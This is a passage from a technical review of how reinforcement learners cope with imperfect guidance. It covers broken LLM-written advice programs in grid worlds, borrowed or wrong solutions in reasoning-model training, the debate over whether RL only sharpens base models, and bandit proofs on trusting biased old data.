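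As the formula predicts, more samples didn't fix the warm start or Blend on the three harder robots. The number of samples mattered most for the mixture. With only 8 samples on the rearing task, it scored 0.243 below ProxPI because half of those few samples were wasted, but with 128 the gap had closed. Spreading the samples more widely fixed the warm start only on the flat arm, and only at extreme settings.

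A partly wrong policy can also cause failure. Im and colleagues kept the obstacle in place and mixed a good plan with the policy's bad plan in varying proportions. When the bad plan made up 30% of the mix, the warm start already failed in all 50 runs on the flat arm, while ProxPI succeeded in every run at every proportion.

They also tried a real arm whose policy had learned to reach a single point. When the target moved, the warm start stayed near the old point, and ProxPI reached the new one about six seconds later. But ProxPI also collapsed when they raised the penalty weight far enough, and it did so at a lower weight on the full robot arm than on the two simpler robots. They kept the weight fixed during each run and leave adjusting it based on how well the policy fits to future work.

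## Advice written by a language model, with steps broken on purpose

The priors so far had to be collected first, from recordings or from agents trained on earlier tasks. A language model can write advice from a description of the task alone, but some of it will be wrong. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) checked 30 hints that a model gave to a grid-world agent, and 73% named the best action. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews ways for a system to adjust how much it relies on a language model, and describes the research on this as limited so far.

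Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, ran one of the more controlled experiments. They took a program that gave good advice, broke chosen parts of it, and measured how well an agent learned from what was left.

### A small program as the adviser

The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, advised the agent through a short program it wrote, which picks an action in each situation. The program for unlocking a door, for example, is a list of rules in order of priority. If a locked door is directly ahead, unlock it. Otherwise, if a key is directly ahead, pick it up. Otherwise, if a key is in view, turn or walk towards it. Kadkol and Wong ran each program, and if it failed, they described the failure to the model and asked for a new version. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six.

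The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of cells. The agent receives a reward of up to 1 for completing a task, less if it is slow, and 0 if it fails. When the programs had the same limited view, some sent the agent round in circles or made it alternate between the same few actions.

The learner is a DQN agent, which uses a neural network to estimate the Q-value of each action. Throughout training, the program also guides its exploration:

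| How the agent chooses a step | Start of training | After a fifth of training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 2.5% |
| Following the program | 25% | 2.5% |
| Highest Q-value | 50% | 95% |

The shares change steadily between these two points and then stay fixed. For most of training, the program decides only one step in forty.

### Two ways to prepare the Q-network

Kadkol and Wong also used the program to train the Q-network before the agent started to practise. Their first method runs the program and keeps only the episodes that succeed. The network learns from these episodes through ordinary Q-learning updates and a version that looks ten steps ahead, which spreads the reward back faster. Because the data contain only the actions the program took, the network tends to repeat them, including the mistakes.

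The second method, value warmstart, teaches the network which states are promising without telling it what to do there:

1. The program plays 200 episodes, and the method keeps the failures as well as the successes.
2. A separate network learns to copy the program's actions. The program can see the whole grid in this version, but the copy sees only what the agent sees.
3. The copy plays another 200 episodes, and a critic learns V(o), the average discounted reward that followed each observation o.
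4. The Q-network starts with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

Suppose the agent's current observation has a value of 0.50, turning left leads to an observation with a value of 0.60, and turning right leads to one with a value of 0.40. Both actions start at 0.50, so the agent has no preference. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning moves the value of turning left towards 0.594 and the value of turning right towards 0.396. After trying each action, the agent starts to prefer left, even if it has never reached the goal and the program usually turned right. With a table of Q-values instead of a network, this initialization would be equivalent to potential-based shaping with V as the potential.

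### Breaking one or two steps

In the main test, the agent had to complete eight steps: find a key, pick it up, go to a locked door, unlock it, go to a spot where it could put down the key, drop it there, find a box in the next room and pick that up. Kadkol and Wong started with a program that did all eight correctly, then replaced the rules for one or two steps with random actions. They did this for five of the steps individually and for all ten pairs of those five, and trained agents with five random seeds in each case.

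An agent without any advice stayed near zero throughout. With value warmstart and one broken step, returns mostly reached about 0.9:

| Broken step | Return of the program alone | Return of the agent that learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Unlocking the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Going to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
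| Finding the box | About 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

Breaking the key pickup or the unlocking did little damage because each needs only one correct action. An agent that acts at random next to a door will soon unlock it by accident, and if it wanders off, the intact rule for going to the door brings it back. In these two cases the program was already almost as good as the trained agent, which left little to learn. Walking somewhere takes many correct moves, which random actions rarely produce. The agents that had to learn to reach the door or the box are therefore better evidence of learning, and they ended up performing much better than the programs that advised them.

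With two broken steps, most agents reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. Learning was slowest when the broken steps were going to the door and finding the box. In that case, the return levelled off around 0.6 and varied a lot between runs.

All of these agents had help from the program during exploration as well as from the starting values. Kadkol and Wong didn't test the two kinds of help separately on the broken programs, so it is unclear how much the starting values contributed. The program also had access to the whole grid, which gave the advised agents an advantage over the unaided one.

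### The collapse after copying the advice

Agents that used the first method with the same broken programs generally started well, because they already repeated the programs' actions. Their returns then fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and a million training steps. By two million, agents whose programs had one broken step had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7. With both the key pickup and the box search broken, the return was about 0.2. Even agents whose programs scored 0.88 ended up with lower returns than if they had followed the program without learning.

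Kadkol and Wong explain that new experience overwrote the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the broken step. An update for one action also changes the network's estimates for the others, so it can give a wrong action the highest estimate. The agent then stops doing what used to work and gets no reward, which leaves it little information about how to recover. Its replay buffer held only 100,000 steps, so its own experience had probably pushed out the successful episodes long before returns reached their lowest point. DQfD avoids this by never overwriting its demonstrations, and Palenicek and colleagues used a KL penalty to prevent a similar loss of skill.

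Value warmstart avoids the collapse because the agent has no copied actions to unlearn. Its returns start near zero, since it has no initial preference among actions, and then rise steadily. Its first preferences come from its own experience, so later experience is less likely to contradict them. It can also start improving before it finds the goal, as in the example with the two turns.

This explanation is plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways. The first method learns only from successes, while the second also learns from failures. The first also copies a program that sees the whole grid, so some of the copied actions depend on things the agent can't see. That may have made them easier to lose. In another test, where the programs had the same view as the agent, copying the two better ones didn't lead to a collapse.

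### Worse advice, written by hand

In that other test, Kadkol and Wong wrote a bad, a good and a best program for each of three tasks and used them all with the first method. The bad program reacted only to the cell directly ahead and didn't check whether the agent was carrying anything, so it might try the door before fetching the key.

On the eight-step task, the agent with the bad program got almost no reward for the first 500,000 steps and then levelled off near 0.1. The agents with the other two programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. The bad advice was nearly useless, but it probably did no harm compared with learning from scratch, since an unaided agent makes almost no progress on this task.

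On the two easier tasks, agents reached similar returns within a million steps with any of the three programs. One of these tasks was walking to a goal in an empty room, which an agent can learn without advice. The bad program ignored the goal there and mostly turned on the spot. This is the closest the experiments come to testing a fallback, but even the bad program generally reached the goal eventually, because the start and goal never moved.

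The main experiment is much further from such a test. The broken steps were random, so they never led the agent systematically in the wrong direction, and at least six of the eight steps stayed correct. The unaided agent also never learned the task, so an agent that rejected all the advice would have failed too, and the experiment could not have shown that a fallback worked. It does show that an agent can fill in one or two missing steps when the rest of the advice is right.

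Completely wrong advice might not be disastrous for value warmstart. If the program never reached the goal, every return would be zero, the critic would learn a value of about zero everywhere, and the agent's initial Q-values would give it no guidance. But the first method would never get started, because it keeps running the program until it has collected enough successful steps.

The program would still interfere with exploration. Suppose the goal is ten steps to the right, the program always steps left, and the agent's own choices are no better than coin tosses. At the start of training, an attempt would succeed about once in 18,000 times, compared with once in 1,024 for purely random steps. After the program's share had dropped to 2.5%, it would succeed about once in 1,300. The fading therefore removes most of the damage, provided the agent hasn't run out of time.

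### Following every suggestion

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, tested advice on tasks where the unaided agent did make some progress. Two small language models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, suggested single actions in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. In one task the agent had to go to an object, and in the other it had to do the same among distracting objects. Each agent trained for 60 episodes, with 20 random seeds. With the smaller model as adviser, the results were:

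| Agent | One object, return | Calls to the model | With distractions, return | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Asks selectively | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking for advice cut the return by about 40% on the first task and by more than half on the second, and the larger model did hardly any better. This is clear negative transfer during training. But the agent followed advice at almost every step, so its score mostly reflects the advice and doesn't show how much the agent had learned.

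Before asking the language model for advice, the selective agent predicts the possible answers and estimates how much each would add to its return. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds the penalty for a call. It follows the suggestion only if, by its own value estimates, the suggested action is close to the best and at least as good as the action it would otherwise have chosen. This agent can fall back on its own learning, and when the penalty is high enough, it stops asking and performs exactly like the agent that never asks.

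Selective asking helped on the first task but made no significant difference on the second, where the agent kept asking for advice that wasn't useful. Shihab and colleagues also found no significant difference between selective asking and a schedule that made the same number of calls early in training. The agent seems to have gained from asking rarely, and there is little evidence that it chose the right moments. In a longer run of 500 episodes, the selective agent's advantage over the agent that never asks shrank and was no longer significant.

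When Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the language model's answers, the agent's check still accepted about 47% of the corrupted answers and only about 65% of the correct ones. With half of the answers corrupted, agents without the check did slightly better on both tasks, apparently because rejecting correct answers hurt more than rejecting corrupted ones helped.

Jain and Grossmann gave the agent each hint as an extra input alongside its view of the grid, so it could learn through ordinary reinforcement learning when to follow the hint and when to ignore it. With a hint every five steps, the agent succeeded 29.5% of the time on the hardest of three tasks, compared with 17.2% without hints, and it did no worse on the other two. Roughly a quarter of the hints were wrong, judging by the sample of 30. The language model made these mistakes itself, so they may be more systematic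 than random actions, but most of the advice was still good.

Advice can also get worse partway through training. In *MIRA*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) store a language model's suggested routes and subgoals in a memory and reward the agent's policy updates for matching them, with a reward that shrinks over time. Late in training, they turned off the filter for unreliable answers and switched to a model that gave a wrong suggestion. The agent learned more slowly and its final return was slightly lower, but its performance didn't collapse. This was a mild test, because the stored advice had lost much of its weight by then. Bad advice did more damage when a different model, Gemma 3, supplied it throughout training. Its advice was to check the door after every pickup, so the agent wasted many steps and performed poorly.

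## Language models trained on another model's solutions

In the work described here, the learner is a language model that learns to solve maths problems, guided by solutions from a stronger model. The learner writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares the answer with a key. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each action is a token (a word or part of one), and the reward is sparse because it comes only at the end of an output that may be thousands of tokens long.

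### Comparing answers within a group

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. The learner writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward R with those of the others:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

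If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from them. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem unsolvable for a model if all 64 attempts fail, and finds that such problems contribute almost nothing to training. *NGRPO* (2025) lets the learner use groups of all-wrong answers by including an imaginary perfect answer when it calculates the advantages, which makes the advantage of every real answer negative. The learner then becomes less likely to repeat its failed answers, but it still has no example of a good one.

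### Seven attempts and one borrowed solution

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LUFFY, a method in which the group of answers for each problem contains seven from the learner and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. If the learner's own answers are all wrong, DeepSeek-R1's solution has a large advantage and the learner imitates it. This advantage shrinks as more of the learner's answers are right, and it reaches zero when all eight are right.

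Because the borrowed solution came from another policy, the algorithm weights each of its tokens by the learner's probability divided by the stronger model's. Yan and colleagues set the stronger model's probability to 1 for simplicity. If the learner gives a borrowed token a probability of π, the update to that token's score is then proportional to π(1 − π), so the least familiar steps have almost no effect. LUFFY replaces π with π/(π + 0.1) in the objective, which multiplies the update by 0.1/(π + 0.1)²:

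| Learner's probability for the borrowed token | Size of update, plain mixing | Size of update, LUFFY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.009 |

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared several ways of using the same borrowed solutions:

| Training | Average on six maths benchmarks | Average on three other benchmarks |
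|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus an imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The second row is the from-scratch baseline, in the sense that the learner had no borrowed solutions. LUFFY beat it by 4.6 points in maths but by only 0.5 on the other benchmarks. Adding an imitation loss made the learner worse than the baseline, even though the solutions were correct. Mixing in the solutions without changing the token weights scored 44.4 in maths, also slightly below the baseline. Changing the token weights raised the score to 47.8, and also removing a limit on the size of updates from the learner's own attempts raised it to 50.1.

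Another model's solutions helped most when a model could not learn on its own. On a set of harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B's training reward fell to zero when it learned only from its own attempts, but rose steadily with LUFFY.

### What a wrong solution would do

LUFFY's experiments never included solutions with wrong answers. Yan and colleagues removed them, along with very long ones, which left about 45,000 of 94,000 problems. The formula shows what would happen otherwise:

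| Own attempts that are right | Borrowed solution | Its advantage | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | Wrong | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 7 | Right | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0 of 7 | Wrong | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0 of 7 | Right | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |

In the first row, two of the eight answers are right, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The wrong borrowed solution gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58, and the learner becomes less likely to write similar solutions. Yan and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation in their runs, so the value there would have been −0.25.

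A wrong solution that the program marks as wrong should therefore do little harm, mainly by taking the place of one of the learner's own attempts. If the learner solves a problem 1% of the time, at least one of eight attempts succeeds in 7.7% of groups, compared with 6.8% for seven attempts. The learner writes the other seven answers entirely by itself, so a bad solution cannot mislead it while it writes them, as a bad adviser that chooses individual steps can.

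However, the program checks only the final answer. A borrowed solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the same advantage as a sound one, and the highest possible advantage if all the learner's attempts fail. LUFFY would then also strengthen the solution's least familiar steps, including the bad ones. This filter can't remove such solutions, so some may have been in LUFFY's training data.

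The answer key can also be wrong, in which case training rewards wrong answers and penalises right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, with a measurable loss even at 20–30%. With every key wrong, accuracy on AIME competition problems was 11.4 points lower than with clean keys. In most of the tests in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), however, performance stayed close to that of clean training with up to 30% wrong keys, though this varied between models. The papers' results differ on how much noise is tolerable, but in both, the learner loses its protection against bad solutions when the reward is wrong.

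### Misleading hints

Few experiments have deliberately misled a language model during reinforcement learning. One of the most useful is in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its method, PieceHint, splits a correct solution into steps, has a stronger model rate their importance, and puts up to three of the most important steps in front of the problem as hints. It removes one hint every second time the problem comes up, so the learner works without hints after seeing the problem at most six times.

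They then spoiled the hints in several ways while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Hints during training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.0 | 88.5 |
| Clean hints | 54.5 | 91.3 |
| Half of the hints corrupted | 52.8 | 90.3 |
| Least important steps chosen | 51.2 | 89.4 |
| Importance ratings randomised | 50.8 | 88.6 |
| Contradictory hints | 50.6 | 88.9 |

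With contradictory hints, the learner kept about 60% of its improvement on AIME but only about 15% on MATH-500. These scores are close to those with randomised ratings, where the steps were correct but often unhelpful. The learner may therefore have lost more from lacking good hints than from receiving bad ones.

The experiment doesn't show whether bad hints were worse than none, because Fang and colleagues didn't train the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without hints. They did include that baseline for a 7-billion-parameter model, where clean hints raised the AIME score from 48.2 to 54.3. If clean hints helped the smaller model as much, then even contradictory hints, which left its score 3.9 points lower than clean hints did, would have been no worse than no hints. This is only a guess, since the two models differ.

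Fang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning corrects bad hints because following them leads to no reward. This works only if the learner sometimes ignores the hints. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a model had to continue from misleading reasoning and at first almost never recovered. Nearly every group of attempts would then contain only wrong answers, so the paper added training on short corrections that led back to a right answer. It found that corrections from a stronger model were less suitable than the learner's own, because the learner was less likely to write them.

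Another safeguard is to use guidance only when the learner cannot learn from its own attempts. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints only if every answer in a small test group gets the same reward. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) generates one extra solution with outside help after all the learner's attempts have failed, and uses it only if the answer is right. Bad guidance then mainly affects problems from which the learner would otherwise have learned nothing. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) also reweights the guided answers so that training still improves the model's performance without guidance.

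### Copying wrong solutions

There is more evidence about models that only imitate wrong solutions, with no reward to correct them. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained some learners on the 22,222 right solutions and others on the 25,778 wrong ones. The learners trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the others' accuracy on maths benchmarks. Similarly, in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), training on wrong solutions from a weaker model raised a learner's average score from 30.71% to 43.77%.

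Yu and colleagues explain that the learners mostly learned a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and reasoning step by step. A single arithmetic slip can make the final answer wrong while most of the solution remains a good example. Wrong answers from a capable model are therefore only mildly wrong guidance, like a demonstration of the right task with a few bad actions.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific error in *ErrOPD*. They trained the adviser to stop after the seventh item about 20% of the time when the task was to score eight items and list the results. The learner, which almost never made this mistake, was trained by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own lists and the adviser's probabilities provided feedback on every token.

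Whether the learner copied the mistake depended on the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL pulls the learner towards the tokens the adviser would choose, and it raised the learner's error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Reverse KL gives feedback in proportion to the learner's own probability of choosing a token, and it raised the error rate by less than 0.05 points. If the learner makes the mistake 0.07% of the time and the adviser 20%, the initial push towards the mistake is about 50 times stronger with forward KL than with reverse KL.

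However, reverse KL mainly delayed the problem. In longer training, 3 of 8 runs with one model picked up the mistake. When that model already made the mistake in 0.11% of its answers, the error spread within the original 42 steps. A learner that resists an adviser's rare mistakes in this way will also be slow to learn any useful behaviour that the learner itself rarely shows.

Even a strong adviser can give misleading feedback on a weaker learner's work. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared advisers' feedback with the checked rewards for answers written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The feedback conflicted with the rewards 30.6% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter adviser and 50.6% of the time with a 235-billion-parameter one. The larger adviser rated most of the learner's answers poorly, whether they were right or wrong, probably because it would have written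 them differently. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) discards an attempt if the adviser's overall feedback on it conflicts with the reward.

### What "from scratch" can mean

A language model that ignores all solutions from other models still isn't learning from scratch in the way AlphaGo Zero did, because its pretraining on human text gives it a prior over everything it writes. Training from a randomly initialised network would be hopeless, because with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, random choices would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵² attempts.

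"Zero RL" is reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained base model, without first training it on example solutions. The baseline for judging another model's solutions is the same pretrained model trained without them, as in Yan and colleagues' experiments. This comparison shows whether the solutions helped, but not whether pretraining did, because both models were pretrained.

The learner's fallback is therefore only as good as its pretrained model. If that model gives the right approach almost no probability, rejecting a bad solution leaves the learner with another bad prior. Whether it can then recover depends largely on how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do.

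### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it doesn't take a model beyond this at all. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

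With a large k, this shows which problems a model can solve at least occasionally. Suppose that training greatly improves one problem but loses another:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt (pass@1) | 3% | 30% |
| Average, 256 attempts (pass@256) | 96% | 50% |

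Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several models, in maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models also assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

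A model given many attempts may reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. For 24 of 25 hard school-level problems, at least one of the base model's right answers had sound reasoning. The same was true of 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the base models' advantage.

A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, which suggests that imitating a stronger model can teach something that reinforcement learning alone did not.

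### Dropping or resetting the reference

When Yue and colleagues compared algorithms without a KL penalty for leaving the pretrained model, the base model still won at large k, so the penalty does not fully explain why training adds so little. Adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Yan and colleagues also trained without one, as did Fang and colleagues. Dropping the penalty removes the pull back towards the pretrained model, but the learner still starts from that model and practises on whatever it is likely to write.

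In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues replied to the sharpening argument. They kept the KL penalty but trained for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the learner. They reported that the trained model then solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

The single-choice formula for the KL penalty shows why a reset can help. Suppose the right action is worth 1 more than the alternative, the pretrained model gives it a probability of 1%, and α is 0.5. Each time training settles, the odds of the right action are e², or about 7.4, times what they were in the reference:

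| Reference model | Chance of the right action after training |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7% |
| After one reset | 36% |
| After two resets | 80% |
| After three resets | 97% |

With a fixed reference, the learner would stay at 7% however long it trained. Gong and colleagues' iterative method overcomes a poor starting policy in a similar way, by copying an improved policy before each new round. But resets can't help with an action the learner never tries, and they preserve any bad habit that earned reward in an earlier round.

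### The dispute in late 2026

Later experiments contradict the strongest form of the sharpening claim, that training never lets a model solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some went from unsolved in 256 attempts to solved, while others went from solved to unsolved. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, presumably because later attempts sometimes succeeded. Training on easier problems could lower it. A fall in pass@256 may therefore come from too much practice on problems the model can already solve, and may hide any new ones it has learned to solve.

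*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports two phases in the training of a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper attributes this to the model first discovering ways of reasoning that lay dormant after pretraining and then learning to use them reliably. If those ways of reasoning were already present, the result only partly supports the view that training creates new abilities.

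Some papers still defend the sharpening view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only reweight what the base model already produces, and that expanding this range requires outside solutions or search. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 training checkpoints. Its accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its internal activity did not get better at distinguishing sound reasoning from mistakes, which they take as evidence of sharpening. Yet pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that it fell.

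Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is only about 2.5%, so researchers using that test would usually classify the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the chance per attempt to 10%, pass@256 becomes nearly 100%. Researchers could describe this change as a new ability or as an existing solution becoming a thousand times more likely.

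A learner with a wrong prior needs a first success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer, so training on many such problems will produce a few successes that reinforcement learning can build on. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, training will almost certainly produce none, even with longer training or a reset reference model. A correct solution from another model could supply that first success, which is why LUFFY filtered its solutions so carefully.

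## A proof that the gain from good data carries a risk from bad data

Most of the designs so far aim to benefit from good guidance and do no worse than learning from scratch when the guidance is bad. Some came close, though APC still learned slightly more slowly than its baseline in a maze where all its priors were wrong. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved that in one simple kind of problem no learner can do both unless it knows a limit on how wrong its guidance may be.

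### Bandits and regret

The problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses among the same K options T times. Each option gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown average, and the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. Choices don't affect the rewards available later, so a bandit is reinforcement learning with a single state and episodes of one step.

An option's gap is the difference between its average reward and the best option's. Regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, is then

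regret = sum over all options of (gap × number of tries)

If a learner tries an option with a gap of 0.1 two hundred times, its regret is 20.

The from-scratch learner here is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It gives every option the score

average reward so far + √(2L/n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the option and L grows with the logarithm of the number of choices made. It then chooses the option with the highest score. UCB mostly stops trying a worse option when the square-root bonus becomes smaller than the gap, after about log T / gap² tries. Each try costs the gap, so the regret is about log T / gap for each worse option. Both formulas leave out constant factors.

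Suppose the learner also has old data, as when a company launching a product in Singapore has sales figures from the United States. If the learner knows that the old data are accurate, it can treat them as its own experience. With m old rewards for a worse option, the regret from that option falls to about log T / gap − m × gap, or almost zero if m is large. Cheung and Lyu asked whether a learner that doesn't know if the old data are accurate could beat UCB when they are and keep UCB's guarantee when they are not.

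### Two worlds with the same old data

Their proof that it can't uses two options and two possible worlds. The learner has the same old data in both worlds, but the best option differs:

| | Average in the old data | Average now, accurate world | Average now, misleading world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.002 |

Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Cheung and Lyu write the gap in the accurate world as T^(−β) and consider any learner whose regret in that world is at most C × T^(β−ε) × log T. The numbers here come from setting T = 10¹², β = 1/4, ε = 1/5 and C = 1, so the regret can be at most about 110.

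Each try of option 2 lowers the expected reward by 0.001 in the accurate world, so this learner can try it only about 110,000 times on average in a trillion choices. That is too few tries to recognise the misleading world, because an average of 110,000 rewards has a typical error of 1/√110,000, or about 0.003, which is as large as the difference between −0.001 and 0.002.

An inequality from statistics makes this precise. If the learner tries option 2 n times on average in the accurate world, and option 2's averages in the two worlds differ by d, then

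P(mostly option 2, accurate world) + P(mostly option 1, misleading world) ≥ ½ exp(−nd²/2)

With n = 110,000 and d = 0.003, the right-hand side is about 0.30. The first probability is less than one in a million, because the learner rarely tries option 2 in the accurate world. In the misleading world, it therefore has about a 30% chance or more of choosing option 1 at least half of the time. Each of those choices costs 0.002, so the expected regret is at least 300 million. Cheung and Lyu's published formula uses looser constants and gives about 34 million:

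| Learner | Regret in the accurate world | Regret in the misleading world |
|---|---|---|
| Any learner that gains this much from the old data | At most 110 | At least 34 million |
| UCB, leaving out constants | About 28,000 | About 14,000 |
| UCB, guarantee with constants | At most 3.6 million | At most 1.8 million |

In the misleading world, the learner that gained from accurate data does almost 20 times worse than UCB's guarantee (34 million against 1.8 million). These are the fair figures to compare because both include their constants.

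More old data would not help, because even the exact old averages would not show whether they still held. The learner's new data would not reveal any error either, because the learner keeps choosing option 1, and the old data are right about that option. If the old data had overstated option 1 instead, choosing it would have revealed the error.

A learner can reduce the risk by trying option 2 more often, but it then gives up some of the gain. The same inequality gives:

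| Average tries of option 2 in the accurate world | Regret there | Least possible regret in the misleading world |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 480 million |
| 110,000 | 110 | 300 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 5.6 million |
| 2 million | 2,000 | 58,000 |

Two million tries may be enough to recognise this misleading world, but not one where option 2 is only slightly better. If option 2's average were 0.0004 in that second world, this learner's regret would be at least 14 million, compared with at most 9 million for UCB.

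A trillion choices is far more than most agents ever make. With C = 1 and β = 1/4, the published result needs numbers that large and doesn't apply at ten million choices. But the inequality also holds for far fewer choices. Suppose there are 10,000 choices, the gap in the accurate world is 0.1, and the learner tries option 2 ten times on average. If option 2's true average is 0.2, the expected regret is over 300, while UCB's is about 50, ignoring constant factors.

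### Favouring one option

Lattimore (2015) had already shown in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that favouring one option raises the worst-case regret against another, even without old data. If a learner makes T choices among K options and limits its worst-case regret against one option to B, its worst-case regret against some other option must be at least about TK/B. With two options and a trillion choices, a learner that treats both equally can keep its worst-case regret against each near a million. Lowering one to 1,000 raises the other to about a billion. These figures leave out constant factors.

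Relying on a prior carries much less risk if the learner sees the rewards of all the options after every choice. For that case, Lattimore cites a regret bound of about √(T log(1/ρ)), where T is the number of choices and ρ is the prior weight on the best option. Reducing ρ from 50% to 1% multiplies this bound by only about 2.6. A bandit learner sees only the reward of the option it chooses, so a prior that steers it away from an option also keeps it from seeing the rewards that would show the prior is wrong.

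### A limit on the bias

Cheung and Lyu's own method, MIN-UCB, avoids the impossibility by asking for an extra piece of information. For each option, someone must supply a number V that is at least as large as the difference between the old average and the current one. MIN-UCB then calculates two upper bounds on the option's current average. One is UCB's usual score:

new average + √(2L/n)

The other combines n new rewards with m old ones:

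(n × new average + m × old average)/(n + m) + √(2L/(n + m)) + V × m/(n + m)

The square root is smaller here because there are more data, but the last term allows for the largest possible bias. MIN-UCB scores each option by the smaller of its two bounds and chooses the option with the highest score.

Taking the smaller bound is safe if V is large enough, because both bounds are then very likely to be above the true average. The best option's score therefore stays high enough for the learner to keep considering it. When a worse option gets a lower score, the learner wastes fewer tries on it.

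If V is infinite, MIN-UCB becomes ordinary UCB, because the combined bound is infinite too. The guarantee fails if V is too small. For example, if V is 0 in the misleading world and the old data are unlimited, the combined bound for option 2 stays at −0.001, while option 1's score stays at about 0. After trying each option once, the learner would almost certainly choose option 1 every time, with a regret of about 2 billion.

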